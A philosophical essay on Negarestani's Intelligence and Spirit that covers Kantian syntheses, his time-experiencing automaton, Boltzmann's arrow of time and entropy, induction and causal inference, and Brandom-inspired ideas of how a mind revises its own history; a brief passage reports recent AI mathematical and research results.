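# Reza Negarestani on time, history and the artificial mind in Intelligence and Spirit

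## How a mind comes to experience time, from Kant to Negarestani's automaton

In *Intelligence and Spirit* (2018), the Iranian philosopher Reza Negarestani asks what makes a mind possible and whether anyone could build one. He studied systems engineering in Iran, as he recalls in Gironi's interview *Engineering the World, Crafting the Mind*, and he approaches the mind as an engineer might, asking what it does before asking what it consists of. On this functional view, a mind is a set of abilities, such as judging and revising one's aims, together with the capacities those abilities require. He takes the list of capacities mainly from Immanuel Kant, who asked in the eighteenth century what a mind must be able to do to have experience at all. He also draws on G. W. F. Hegel, a generation after Kant, for the idea that mind, or *Geist*, belongs to a community with a shared language and not to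 a single brain.

Negarestani wants to build an artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means an artificial agent, or a group of them, with at least all the theoretical and practical abilities of humans. In an earlier paper, *An Outside View of Ourselves as a Toy Model AGI*, he argues that it should match our abilities but depart from our *transcendental structure*, which is whatever shapes and limits an agent's experience in advance: its nervous system, the way it moves about, the grammar of its language, its scientific theories and its institutions. "Transcendental" is Kant's word for what concerns the conditions of experience. Any mind would need some of these conditions, while others are accidents of being human, but the two kinds look alike from the inside. Negarestani's main test case for this distinction is time.

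### Kant on time and the three syntheses

Early in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781, revised 1787), Kant argues that time is a form of intuition, a built-in way in which a mind like ours takes in particular things. In his view, we cannot have learned it from experience, because to notice that one event follows another, we must already place both in time. He concludes that everything we can ever experience is in time, but that things as they are apart from our experience are not in time at all.

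Most commentators find that implausible, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's View of the Mind and Consciousness of Self*. It also raises the more awkward question of why the mind puts one impression before another if what reaches us from outside has no temporal order. Kant seems to have had no answer. Negarestani can answer the question for his machine, because things trigger its sensors in some order, but only because his thesis is weaker than Kant's. He holds that we are not entitled to infer the nature of time from our experience of it, and he leaves open whether time exists apart from experience and, if so, what it is like.

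Experience requires more than a form of intuition. Sensory input comes in bits, and Kant insists that the senses never combine them. The mind has to do that, and he calls this combining synthesis. In the first edition (A99–A110), he divides synthesis into three operations.

Kant's own example is drawing a line in thought. He says that at any single instant a representation can only be a unity, with no parts distinguished in it. To represent the line as having many parts, the mind must run through them one after another and take them together, which Kant calls the *synthesis of apprehension*.

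But by the time you reach the fifth centimetre, the first four have gone. If you had forgotten them, you would have one short stretch in mind at every moment and never a line. Kant says the same of thinking through the time from one noon to the next. If you lost the afternoon while thinking of the night, you would never form the thought of a whole day. So the mind must bring the earlier parts back as it moves on to the later ones. Imagination carries out this *synthesis of reproduction*, since the earlier parts are no longer there to sense. Kant thinks it is inseparable from apprehension, which makes sense because the mind can't take parts together if it has already lost some of them.

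Kant's third operation is the *synthesis of recognition* in a concept, and counting shows why it is needed. Suppose you count a row of coins, and the earlier coins come back to mind as you go. Kant says that if you forget you have been adding each one to the others, you will never know that a total is building up. You have to recognise that the coin you now recall is the one you counted a moment ago, and that it belongs with the present coin under a rule, here the rule for forming a number. For Kant, a concept is a rule of this sort.

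Recognition also requires that whoever counted the first coin be the one who counts the fifth, and that she be able to take both counts as her own. Kant holds that everything given in intuition necessarily relates to an "I think" in the same subject. He calls this awareness *pure apperception* and regards it as an act of the mind, which sensibility could never produce. It is more than a background feeling of being oneself, because someone who can attach "I think" to a thought can also defend or withdraw it, and so can answer for it.

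The examples show the difference between having states in a sequence and being aware of the sequence, and Negarestani's account of time-consciousness depends on this difference. Suppose a thermometer reads cold at noon and warm at one o'clock. Its states occur in an order, but nothing in it represents that order, because the cold state is gone when the warm one arrives. Storing both readings on a tape would not be enough, because playing the tape just produces a second sequence of cold and then warm. To be aware that the room has warmed up, the device would need a single state that represents both readings and marks one as earlier.

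### From syntheses to parts

Negarestani treats Kant's three operations as a list of components for building a mind. In the paper he separates "realizabilities", the abilities that a mind exercises, from "realizers", the capacities it needs to have those abilities. On this reading, Kant starts from an ability we plainly have and works out which capacities anyone would need to have it. Since this procedure makes no reference to neurons, a builder may use anything that performs each role. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry likewise describes Kant as holding a functionalist view of the mind, almost two centuries before Hilary Putnam gave functionalism its official form in the 1960s.

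Negarestani describes each synthesis as compressing and ordering data to find something that stays the same while the input varies. Apprehension sorts a confusion of simultaneous impressions by giving them places and times. Reproduction uses memory to carry earlier impressions forward until they form a stable image of a single item. Recognition uses a concept to relate past and present representations to one object. This division is tidier than Kant's, in which apprehension already runs through impressions one after another. It suits someone building a mind, but it obscures the fact that a module that assigns times to impressions must have some way of telling earlier from later before reproduction begins.

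His example is a toy robot made of Lego. The blocks stand for images, the various aspects under which a thing appears, and their shapes and colours stand for the raw matter of those images. The "pictorial motif", roughly the design of the finished model, stands for the concept of a robot as someone uses it in a judgement. The motif determines which blocks belong and how they go together, so the builder can take a red brick and a grey brick as aspects of one robot. The motif also depends on the blocks, since only blocks that can be combined in space and time can produce it. A diagram in the paper also distinguishes what I see *of* the blocks, which takes only sensing and imagination, from what I see them *as*, which takes a concept.

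The Lego model illustrates recognition well, because it takes a design to determine what to make of a heap of bricks. It illustrates time badly, because the bricks stay where they are. When the builder turns to the arms, the legs are still on the table, so there is no need to reproduce them in imagination. The finished robot also bears no trace of the order of assembly. Kant's imaginary line is a better model of time because its earlier parts vanish and have to be reproduced.

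The motif is also a strained comparison for Kant's concept, because a picture on a box is another image, while a concept is a rule. A person with the picture still has to know how to follow it. The example also relies on a builder who already has a memory and a sense of before and after, and it does not explain how anyone comes to have them.

### The automaton

Negarestani's central thought experiment replaces the builder with a mechanism. He calls it a toy model, a deliberately simplified model that exposes hidden assumptions. In Urbanomic's *This I, or We or It, the Thing, Which Speaks*, an extract from the book's third chapter, he gives an imaginary automaton four features. It has recurring goals, chiefly to keep itself going, which put pressure on it much as biological needs do on an animal. Its wiring is layered, from simple modules up to a global workspace that its goal-directed behaviour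 can draw on. It has several kinds of sensor, along with modules that integrate their data within each sense and across the senses, whether or not the signals arrive together. Finally, it has a memory that encodes, retrieves, transfers and discards impressions. Negarestani sees this memory as a process of construction, or simulation, that plays a part in what the machine is doing now, rather than as a storehouse.

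The automaton's memory matters most for its experience of time. Unlike a tape recording, a memory that rebuilds the past can set an earlier impression beside a present one within a single working state, and can also anticipate what usually comes next. In *Some Unsettling Kantian News as Delivered by Boltzmann*, an extract from the fourth chapter published by Urbanomic, Negarestani credits the automaton with an "ur-awareness" of past, present and future. He traces it to the machine's responses to things that strike its senses, to a memory that both constructs and anticipates, and to "meta-awarenesses" that build on that memory.

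In an invented example, the automaton rolls towards a wall, and its sensors produce a state that registers the wall as small, then one that registers it as large. Its memory reconstructs the small view while the large one is current, and a further state, which is about its other states, represents the two views together as small-then-large. The automaton anticipates a collision and turns aside.

It is hard to explain what marks the reconstructed view as *earlier* rather than as a second, fainter wall. A time-stamp, which an engineer would probably add, is only more data until the machine does something with it. On a functional account, the machine would respond differently to the two orders, turning aside when the wall looks small and then large, and carrying on when it looks large and then small. That would give it a crude distinction between before and after, though it would have no words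 for them.

Any of these ingredients could have been different. With slower sensors, two flashes would merge into one. With a different memory, the automaton could survey a longer or shorter span at once. Negarestani therefore describes the ur-awareness as a contingent construct of the machine's design. In the paper he argues more generally that an agent that can take in and respond to things must synthesise impressions and keep track of their sequence, but that no law fixes how it does so or what the resulting awareness is like. This leaves room for artificial agents with a quite different sense of time, and the same contingency applies to human beings.

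### Why tense needs company

At this stage the automaton still cannot think that the wall *was* small. In the extract from chapter 5 published by Urbanomic as *This I, or We or It, the Thing, Which Speaks* (Objectivity and Thought), Negarestani says that the machine can pick up associations in the order in which things appear to it, but cannot make or criticise claims about them. Even when the wall-avoider misfires, it cannot be mistaken, because it has not taken a position on anything.

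Someone who says "It was small" accepts that "It is small" would have been right at some earlier moment, and anyone who had a better view may object. Tensed claims, like other claims, are linked by inference to further claims that they support or rule out. Negarestani illustrated the general point with colour in a conversation with his editor, Mackay, at the book's launch. Someone who judges that something is blue accepts that it has a colour and rules out its being red.

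The machine therefore needs other machines, and in chapter 5 Negarestani makes two changes. The automaton joins a system of many automata, each of which is part of the others' environment, and it gains devices for producing sounds to communicate. Sound is a detail of this toy universe and another medium would have served, but the community is necessary. On Negarestani's view, a solitary machine that corrected its memory against its own logs would only bring one of its states into line with another. Nothing would yet count as getting the past *right*, because that takes a standard to which speakers hold one another.

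In his review *The Child Is the Parent of the Geist* (2019), Moynihan explains that Negarestani calls the automaton Kanzi, after a bonobo with an aptitude for artificial languages. Moynihan follows Kanzi's education up to the point where it can have an objective world in view. Judging by ours, its sense of time would still be confused. In chapter 4, Negarestani complains that our ordinary ideas of time and causality are each defined in terms of the other, already in Kant, and that neither has a satisfactory definition of its own.

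### Sellars, Rosenberg and the circle of analogy

Much of this framework comes from the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars, who argued that having a sensation is different from having a justified belief about it. In *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956), Sellars tells of a man named Jones, whose people can talk about public objects and behaviour but have no notion of inner thoughts. Jones invents the notion by modelling thoughts on spoken sentences. Sellars liked to call such constructions myths, as Moynihan points out, and Kanzi's upbringing is a myth of the same kind. *Stupidity & Geist* (Triple Ampersand, 2019) finds that Negarestani departs from Sellars on how inferential rules relate to behaviour that merely exhibits a pattern. The wall-avoider has to get from such behaviour to inferential rules in order to speak.

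Jay Rosenberg, who studied with Sellars, is the more direct source for the reading of Kant. In *Accessing Kant* (2005), Rosenberg calls his interpretation generally Sellarsian. He distinguishes an "Apollonian" approach, which carefully reconstructs the historical Kant, from a "Dionysian" one, which applies Kant to current problems. Negarestani used both labels at his book launch, and a reading that turns the syntheses into a specification for a machine is plainly Dionysian. According to Moynihan, Negarestani also took from Rosenberg the acronym CHILD, a "Concept-Having Intelligence of Low Degree", for a beginner in thought, whether human or artificial. He closes the paper with another of Rosenberg's ideas, that the activities which unify the world for a subject also unify the subject, so that when you join up the parts of Kant's line, you also join up the moments of your own thinking.

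The method Negarestani shares with Jones is open to an objection. Somebody has to describe the automaton before it can speak, and they will use the vocabulary of speakers. We learned expressions such as "earlier" and "awareness of the past" along with our tenses. If we credit the machine with a rudimentary past and then explain tensed thought as a development out of it, we seem to assume what we set out to explain. At the launch, Negarestani himself raised the broader worry that if we recognise minds only by analogy with our own, we may be projecting our own image onto everything. He thought AGI research had failed to address the question.

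In the paper, he replies that the circle is "virtuous". Beings who think in concepts can describe things only in language, including whatever comes before concepts. More importantly, he says, the automaton's dealings with its surroundings have an order of their own, which our concepts reflect and make explicit, and our language evolved in part from such structures. We may therefore start by ascribing awareness to the machine only by analogy, then add capacities one at a time. The additions that turn it into a speaker also make the analogy unnecessary, because by the end the machine literally has the awareness we ascribed to it.

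The appeal to language does not achieve much, because even the only vocabulary we have may mislead us. The claim about order matters more, and it needs support that is not circular. The engineering detail helps here, because we can say which sensor state caused which memory trace, and how the machine would behave if the two states came in reverse, without attributing awareness to it. Timing the machine with a clock is not circular either. The account becomes viciously circular if it uses awareness that we have only attributed to the machine to explain what the mechanism cannot. The term "meta-awareness" needs particular care, since a state that surveys one's other states in their order is very nearly what the account was supposed to explain.

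Sellars held that a model comes with a commentary that limits the analogy. For example, thoughts are like sentences, but thinking does not involve a hidden tongue moving. Negarestani seems to follow this practice when he labels the automaton's sensations "σ- and τ-related" in one of the paper's diagrams. The Greek letters apparently stand for relations that resemble spatial and temporal ones but are not identical to them.

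With that sort of commentary, the circle looks harmless enough for sequence, the fact that one thing follows another, but not for direction. Our tenses treat the past and the future differently, and a machine that we describe in tensed language will inherit that difference whether or not its design requires it. In the paper, Negarestani doubts that the tensed structure of natural language is fit for investigating objective time, and he finds the same bias in the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann's explanation of why entropy increases.

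## Why the felt direction of time may not belong to the world

In the fourth chapter of *Intelligence and Spirit*, Negarestani turns from the automaton to people, who speak in tenses and feel that time runs from the past into the future. His earlier paper contains a detailed version of the argument and distinguishes a modest claim from a stronger one. The modest claim, which he sets against Kant's, is that we cannot learn what time is like from experiencing it. This applies to our tensed verbs and to our sense that the present moves. He also rules out what the astronomer Arthur Eddington called a "private door", an insight into the passing of time that Eddington thought consciousness gives us and no instrument could provide.

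Negarestani's stronger claim, which he calls "sinister", is that there is a good chance the observer's make-up has distorted any picture in which time runs one way and the present objectively stands out. He extends this to the idealised observer in physics. If he is right, this is a problem for much of science, because scientists explain events by citing laws and antecedent (that is, earlier) conditions, and describe a system's state by how it would respond to what might happen to it next. He thinks the fields that depend on these notions, including cognitive science and AI, may have to revise them heavily or even abandon them.

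His case study is Boltzmann's attempt to explain why entropy, roughly a measure of disorder, increases.

### Where the asymmetry enters

Gas escapes from an open bottle and doesn't return, but the mechanical laws that govern its molecules would allow it to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thermodynamic Asymmetry in Time* asks how time-asymmetric laws of thermodynamics arise in a world whose basic laws may be time-symmetric.

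Physicists know of a small exception to that symmetry, in particles called neutral K mesons. Price (2010), in *Time's Arrow and Eddington's Challenge*, argues that this exception can't explain the asymmetry we observe in time. If it did, antimatter would show the opposite asymmetry, and nobody expects stars made of antimatter to absorb light instead of emitting it.

In his original explanation, from 1872, Boltzmann sorted the molecules of a gas into small cells by position and momentum and worked out how collisions would move them from cell to cell. He argued that, whatever the initial distribution of velocities, a quantity H (essentially entropy with its sign reversed) would fall until the velocities settled into a distribution that James Clerk Maxwell had already described.

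The proof assumes that the velocities of two molecules about to collide are uncorrelated, an assumption known as the *Stosszahlansatz* or molecular chaos. After the collision they generally are correlated, because the molecules have exchanged momentum. In a film of the gas run backwards, molecules would meet with correlated velocities and part with uncorrelated ones. Boltzmann had therefore assumed something that holds in only one direction of time, which is why his H falls towards the future. Price credits Samuel Burbury, an English barrister turned mathematical physicist, with spotting this in the 1890s.

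Josef Loschmidt had already objected that if you reversed the velocity of every molecule, the gas would retrace its path and its entropy would fall, with no violation of the laws of mechanics. Boltzmann replied with a different explanation, which relies on counting. A *microstate* specifies the exact position and velocity of every molecule. A *macrostate* specifies only large-scale features such as pressure and temperature, so a huge number of microstates can share one macrostate. If that number is W, the entropy of the macrostate is

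S = k log W,

where k is a constant and the logarithm is the natural one.

### A hundred molecules

If we track only which half of a box each of 100 molecules is in, there is only one way for all of them to be on the left, so W is 1 and the entropy is zero. There are about 2.9 × 10²⁵ ways to have 70 on the left, which gives an entropy of 58.6k. There are about 1.0 × 10²⁹ ways to have an even split, over 3,000 times as many, which gives an entropy of 66.8k.

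Now suppose 70 of the 100 molecules are on the left, and at each step one molecule, chosen at random, changes sides. The chosen molecule has a 0.7 probability of coming from the left, which leaves 69 there, and a 0.3 probability of coming from the right, which makes 71. The expected number on the left after one step is 0.7 × 69 + 0.3 × 71 = 69.6, so the molecules are likely to become more evenly divided and the entropy is likely to rise.

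We can ask the same question about one step earlier. Any of the 100 molecules might have just moved, so 100 arrangements could have led to the present one. If we assume no special starting state, these arrangements are all equally likely. In 70 of them, the molecule that moved is now on the left, so there were 69 on the left before. In the other 30, it is now on the right, so there were 71. The expected number on the left is again 69.6.

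On these assumptions, there is a 49 per cent chance that the box had 69 on the left before and will have 69 afterwards, which would make the present imbalance a brief peak. The chance that the number on the left is falling from 71 to 69 is only 21 per cent.

More realistic models give the same result. The blog post *Latest Declamations about the Arrow of Time* (2007) considers a microstate chosen at random from those that fit the observed macrostate. Entropy will almost certainly rise whether we follow that microstate into the future or into the past. In our universe, entropy was lower in the past, so we have to impose a low-entropy condition on the past to describe it correctly.

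We can do that in the box by starting with all 100 molecules on the left and keeping the same rule. Over many runs, the average number on the left is 70.6 after 44 steps, 70.1 after 45 and 69.7 after 46. The trend now has a direction, which comes entirely from the starting state.

We therefore need to explain why entropy was so low in the past. *Spirit in the Crypt* (Le, 2019) finds the same conclusion in the fourth chapter of *Intelligence and Spirit*. The paper reaches it too, but in one passage Negarestani calls high entropy in the past the "unnatural" condition. This is backwards, because, statistically, we should expect past entropy to be high and be surprised that it was low.

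He also misplaces the source of the asymmetry when he says that Boltzmann took it from experience by introducing macrostates. A macrostate such as "70 on the left" describes the box equally well in either direction of time, although which macrostates interest us may well depend on what we can observe. The asymmetry comes from the assumption about velocities in the collision proof, and from the starting state in the counting argument. Price prefers the counting argument because it needs only one asymmetry. He adds that the velocity assumption looks redundant, since molecules would fly out of an open bottle even if they never collided.

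### Boltzmann's other worlds

In the 1890s Boltzmann suggested that the low entropy might have arisen by chance. The universe as a whole might be in equilibrium, at maximum entropy, and we might live in one of the rare regions where entropy has dropped. He supposed that living things could exist only in such regions and would call the direction of lower entropy "the past". In that case the universe has no overall past and future, just as it has no overall up and down, and what people mean by these words depends on where they are.

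Negarestani quotes the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who admired this idea and spelled out a consequence. Suppose entropy rises during one era and, after an immensely long equilibrium, falls during another. People in each era would feel that time ran towards higher entropy, so their times would run in opposite directions. Neither group would find out about the other, since nobody could live through the equilibrium between them.

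If that were true, it would be excellent support for the stronger claim, but it runs into a difficulty that the box of molecules has already illustrated. A state of 70 that arises by chance is much more likely to be a peak than the remains of an earlier 80 or 90. In the same way, if our surroundings are a chance fluctuation, entropy is probably at its lowest right now. Price gives the example of Shakespeare's works. It would take a far smaller accident to produce the printed texts directly than to produce the sixteenth century and a poet who went on to write them. Almost all our records and memories would then be false. The physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker made this point in 1939, and I think it is fatal to a hypothesis that itself depends on records of past experiments.

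Modern cosmology offers a better account. About 100,000 years after the big bang, matter was spread extremely evenly through space. In a box of gas, an even spread would mean high entropy. On a cosmic scale, however, gravity pulls matter together, so an even spread is unstable and has low entropy. Stars and galaxies formed from this matter, and most of the irreversible processes we know depend on the sun. Price cites Roger Penrose's estimate that the odds of such an even spread are one in 10 to the power of 10¹²³. Nobody yet knows why matter was spread so evenly.

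In *Time and Chance* (2000), the philosopher David Albert treats the assumption that the universe began in a low-entropy state as a basic part of physical theory, and calls it the Past Hypothesis. He uses it to explain why we have records of the past and none of the future. On this view the asymmetry is a real feature of our universe and would exist even if nobody were there to observe it.

Price agrees that the entropy slope is objective, although he thinks which end we call the future is a matter of convention. But he distinguishes an asymmetry of things *in* time from an asymmetry *of* time itself. If all the chairs in a symmetrical room face the same end, only the arrangement of the chairs needs explaining.

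### Does the present move?

An entropy slope does not by itself make time flow. People also feel that the present moves from earlier events to later ones, and Negarestani argues that this description is a tautology. The argument goes back to the philosopher of science Adolf Grünbaum, whom Negarestani does not mention at that point.

Your experiences of "now" on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday differ, and they have an order. But you can list them from earlier to later or from later to earlier, and both lists describe the same facts. If you claim to have discovered that the Now moves from Monday to Wednesday, you need to say what would be different if it moved the other way. On Tuesday you would still remember Monday and not Wednesday, so the claim reflects only the choice to read the list from earlier to later.

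The asymmetry in the example is real, because each day's experience includes memories of the days on one side only. Grünbaum could accept that. According to the abstract of his *Is there a "flow" of time or temporal "becoming"?* (1973), irreversible processes make the two directions of time differ in structure but give no basis for singling out one of them.

The opposing view is at least as old as Heraclitus. *Being and Becoming in Modern Physics*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes him as treating transience as basic. Tim Maudlin defends a modern version in *The Metaphysics Within Physics* (2007), where he holds that the passage of time is a fundamental feature of the world and that earlier states produce later ones. If he is right, "the Now moves from earlier to later" may still be a tautology, but it would then be true and give no reason to deny that time passes.

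Maudlin also has an answer to a question Negarestani raises against Boltzmann, which is how an initial microstate can explain a final macrostate if the asymmetry between them is what needs explaining. When a gas has just spread through a room, its microstate is very peculiar, because reversing all the velocities would make the gas gather itself up again. Maudlin explains this peculiarity by the gas's history, since the microstate developed from an ordinary earlier state. Someone who told the story backwards would have to start with the peculiar microstate and could give no reason for it. This is a good argument for treating earlier states as explanatory, though it will not persuade anyone who thinks the low-entropy beginning already explains the asymmetry.

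McGilvray (1979), in *A Defense of Physical Becoming*, argues that tensed talk carries commitments Grünbaum cannot account for, and that Grünbaum gives an implausible picture of how speakers coordinate in time. This objection is especially awkward for Negarestani because he thinks minds depend on shared speech. He can reply that people who say "now" to each other need to pick out the same time, which they can do whether or not the present moves.

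These replies don't refute the modest claim. Albert argues from physics and not from how time feels. Maudlin does give weight to our experience of time as passing, but creatures with our memories would have that experience even in a universe where time didn't pass, so it can't settle the matter. Our memories, if we trust them, are evidence that we live on an entropy gradient.

Negarestani's stronger claim fails as he states it. Entropy was lower in the past, and this asymmetry doesn't depend on how observers are made. Scientists can therefore use it to define antecedent conditions without projecting anything onto the world. His suspicion still has some force against the ideas that the present moves or that time itself has a direction, but philosophers still dispute both.

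### From molecules to machine learning

The paper applies this reasoning to AI. Negarestani argues that statistical computation can explain causes only if someone has already specified starting conditions in a way that assumes a direction of time. In the box of molecules, the rule and the number 70 gave 69.6 both forwards and backwards in time, and nothing in the statistics made the earlier state a cause of the later one. He thinks people who expect general intelligence to come from induction alone (generalising from observed patterns) have overlooked this requirement.

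He is close to right, but the missing ingredient need not be a direction of time. Judea Pearl and others have developed methods for inferring what causes what from data without dates. Suppose that either of two switches can ring a bell, and that two people press them independently. Each switch correlates with the bell, but the switches do not correlate with each other. If the bell were a common cause of the presses, they would be correlated, so the bell must be the effect, unless some hidden factor is at work. This inference still depends on an asymmetry, because it assumes that a shared cause makes its effects correlated, while a shared effect leaves its causes independent. That assumption closely resembles Boltzmann's about molecules before and after they collide.

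The book's appendix attacks induction on other grounds. Le says it is aimed at Nick Bostrom's and Eliezer Yudkowsky's picture of superintelligence as an ideal predictor. Negarestani starts from David Hume's point that past regularities do not guarantee future ones. He adds Bertrand Russell's suggestion that the world might have begun five minutes ago, complete with our memories, so anyone who learns from the past has to assume that the records of it are accurate. Boltzmann's fluctuations are a physical version of the same worry. Choosing the simplest theory does not solve the problem, because a false theory may be simpler than the true one. He concludes that a mind needs several methods of inquiry.

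Negarestani goes too far when he calls Hume's problem a "clear refutation" of purely inductive general intelligence. Hume showed that we cannot justify induction without circularity, but a machine does not need a justification to succeed. People rely on their memories without such a justification, and adding deduction does not help if the premises come from the same memories.

In the paper, Negarestani also predicts that when researchers inflate a locally successful method, such as machine learning, into a model of the whole mind, they will sooner or later reach an impasse, after which development "comes to a halt". He is not dismissing AGI, which, as Moynihan notes, the book defends against the charge of being a passing fashion. Deep learning went on to dominate the field, but the book says little about it, according to the forum overview *Reza Negarestani’s Intelligence & Spirit*, whose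 author was still reading the book.

Development has continued. "Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?" (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, December 2026) reports that on 2 December 2026 the AI company Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, that settles the problem. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space maps some nontrivial closed subspace into itself, or, roughly, whether every well-behaved linear transformation of a certain infinite-dimensional space keeps some smaller part of it within itself. An internal Anthropic model found a counterexample, and a formal version of the proof passed computer proof checkers.

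Negarestani gave no date for the stall he warned of, so it could still come, but his warning poorly predicted the years that followed. The result also shows that a system trained on statistical patterns can do more than repeat familiar mathematics.

The model learned statistically, but it produced a deduction, which the proof checkers could verify line by line. The result therefore does not show that induction is enough for general intelligence, and it fits Negarestani's view that a mind needs several methods. It also does not test his claim about causes, because a theorem about operators involves no order in time.

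Experiments are a better test. In "TasteVal" (October 2026), Jaffe and Sherburn had Claude Opus 5.5 design experiments and draw conclusions on eight open-ended AI research tasks, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments. The model used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task from among 24 recruited experts. So a system that began with statistical training can investigate causes very well. But it does so by changing something and then observing what follows, and it learned from text by people who already distinguish causes from effects. Negarestani's point about bare statistics still holds, but it is not much of an obstacle to building an intelligent machine if the direction of time is this easy to supply.

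## How intelligence makes and revises its own history

In the first chapter of *Intelligence and Spirit*, Negarestani claims that a machine must have a conception of itself, and act on it, to have a history in his sense. Being able to tell earlier from later, and causes from effects, is not enough. He restates the claim in *Reengineering Philosophy*, the published version of his conversation with Mackay at the launch. There he says that an intelligence's conception of itself gives it grounds for changing itself, and that the change gives it grounds for a new conception of what it is.

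In the lecture *The Structure of Desire and Recognition*, the American philosopher Robert Brandom calls creatures "essentially self-conscious" when what they take themselves to be is part of what they really are. Most things don't change with how they are regarded. A thermometer works as before if you mistake it for a barometer. But people who regard themselves as a king's subjects will petition him, and if they come to regard themselves as citizens, they may elect a parliament. After running a parliament for a while, they can do things that subjects never had to learn, and they will describe themselves differently again.

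An agent's self-conception is only part of what the agent is. Negarestani admits that it can be far from the truth and that things can then go badly wrong. Citizens who think they are immune to plague will die of it like anyone else. The idea that self-conception helps make agents what they are works best for positions that depend on recognition. Moynihan quotes the philosopher Robert Pippin's remark that priests, knights and citizens are not natural kinds. He thinks that having a mind is also a standing, which agents must earn by answering to one another for what they say.

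Negarestani takes the general idea from Hegel. Kant had treated the basic forms and categories of experience as fixed, while Hegel asked what justified taking them as given. On Negarestani's reading, *Geist* has a history because a community keeps changing its understanding of itself and then changing itself to match.

Lunev-Korobskii reports that Negarestani describes a passage from consciousness to self-consciousness and then to historical consciousness (p. 21). In the example, the king's subjects are conscious when they notice the tax collector coming up the road. They are self-conscious when they think of themselves as subjects who owe the tax and might be wrong about how much. They become historically conscious when they realise that being a subject had a beginning, that their grandparents may have understood it differently, and that they could give it up. Le quotes a passage in which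 Negarestani writes that "a history of history" makes it possible to abolish what is given in history (p. 2). People who know how they came to see themselves as they do can ask whether the reasons were good.

### A past and a history

Negarestani distinguishes having a history from merely having a past (p. 47). Everything that lasts has a past. Volcanoes built a mountain and rain wore it down, for example, but the mountain doesn't act on that past. An agent has a history when its earlier ideas of itself serve as reasons for what it does now, whether it builds on them or rejects them. At the book's launch, Negarestani credited Brandom with the view that philosophy has a history and not just "a nature or a mere past".

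An agent can reconsider its reasons, so it can revise its history even though it cannot alter its past. In 1215 a group of English barons forced King John to accept Magna Carta, chiefly to protect their own property and privileges. Four centuries later the lawyer Edward Coke cited it against the Stuart kings as a guarantee of liberty for English subjects generally. He persuaded people to see an early limit on royal power where they might have seen a quarrel over feudal dues. They could then argue that the king had always been under the law, so Parliament could resist him in the law's name. This gave cautious men a lawful way to do what would otherwise have looked like rebellion.

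Negarestani wants minds to revise their whole conception of themselves. His earlier e-flux essay, *The Labor of the Inhuman, Part II*, describes how. A mind follows a present commitment out to its consequences, then revises the commitment in light of them. This loosens the commitment's tie to the past it came from. A colonist who claimed the ancient liberties of Englishmen while owning slaves had such a consequence to face. Negarestani compares the process to an acid that rushes backward in time, but nothing physical runs backward, since the colonist works out his present commitments in the present.

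### Brandom's judge

In *Some Pragmatist Themes in Hegel's Idealism*, Brandom holds that concepts get all their content from their use. In a passage quoted by the Theopolis Institute, he asks how the ways people have actually applied a term can settle whether it would be correct to apply it to something new. He answers with the example of a common-law judge, who has no statute to consult and must find the law in earlier decisions.

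Suppose one court made a tannery pay a neighbour for smoke that spoiled his crops, and another made a blacksmith pay for hammering at night. In a third case, a landowner complained that a new barn blocked her view, and lost. Now the glare from a new mirrored building makes the house opposite unbearable, and no court has dealt with glare before.

The judge could read the tannery case as a case about physical damage. Glare damages nothing, so the owner of the mirrors would win. But noise damages nothing either, so the blacksmith's case would then look like a mistake. Or she could say the rule was always that you must not send harmful things onto your neighbour's land. Smoke and noise cross the boundary, while a barn that blocks a view sends nothing across. This reading accounts for all three decisions, and under it the owner of the mirrors would have to pay.

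Divine Curation's *Indeterminacy and Norm-Grounding in Brandom* (2020) explains that the judge is responsible to the law but has the authority to interpret it, provided her interpretation coheres with what earlier judges did. Brandom calls a history told this way "expressively progressive", meaning that the cases gradually reveal a rule that seems to have been implicit all along, even though the judge in the tannery case may have been thinking only of crops.

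Her ruling now joins the precedents. She was responsible to the judges before her, but later judges decide whether she met that responsibility. One might object that every visible wall reflects some light next door, so her rule would forbid even whitewashing a wall. He could limit the rule to unusual amounts of light, or set her decision aside and return to requiring physical damage.

### What Negarestani adds

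Negarestani finds the same pattern in science. Einstein treated Newton's theory of gravitation roughly as the judge treated the tannery case. His own theory replaced Newton's, but it had to give Newton's results where gravity is weak and speeds are low. Negarestani said at the launch that we can find the general concept of gravitation only by studying how the two theories are connected.

Brandom uses the example of the judge to explain how concepts get their content. Negarestani extends the idea to the mind that uses the concepts. When judges revise the law of nuisance, they do not change their own eyes, memories or language. Negarestani thinks a mind could revise these too, once it has worked out which of them any mind would need and which are accidental.

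Brandom's judge looks back from the case in front of her, whereas Negarestani, in the second part of his e-flux essay *What Is Philosophy?*, looks back from an imagined point in the future of thought. From there, philosophy appears to have been turning thinking into a systematic programme for freeing intelligence. It has so far played this role tacitly, and he wants philosophers to take it up openly. Mackay called the book's position "the ultimate extrapolation of Brandomian pragmatism", because on this view understanding what intelligence is gives a person the task of transforming themselves.

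The imagined future is the weaker part of this extension. The glare is a real problem that limits what the judge can sensibly say about the older cases, but a vantage point in the future sets no such limit because it contains whatever Negarestani puts there.

### The prehistory of intelligence

Negarestani holds that no present state of affairs can count as the completed whole of history. In a passage Le quotes, he names two things that people mistake for that whole, our current picture of the human being and the capitalist mode of production (p. 8). Similarly, a judge who declared the law complete would only be issuing one more decision, which the next judge could overturn. On this argument, nobody is entitled to announce the end of history, but history could still stop if everyone died or stopped asking questions.

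Negarestani follows Hegel in favouring "determinate" negation as the way to leave a supposed whole behind. This kind of negation rejects a particular thing for a particular reason and keeps whatever that reason depends on. If you reject the human altogether, including language and reasoning, you lose the means of saying which human traits were the problem. Negarestani thinks people who do this end up serving the conservative picture of humanity they hoped to escape (p. 61).

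Negarestani calls our own time "the prehistory of intelligence" (p. 411). At the launch he compared later minds to children who claim independence from their parents. The children recognise and commemorate their parents but do not let them limit what they can become. Humans would then be one special case of general intelligence.

Moynihan goes further and says that any later general intelligence will be bound to recollect us as its past. That doesn't follow. We would be part of such a mind's past whatever it thought of us, but part of its history only if it found reasons in what we did. In the same way, we descend from fish and know a good deal about them, but we don't treat what they did as a precedent for what we do.

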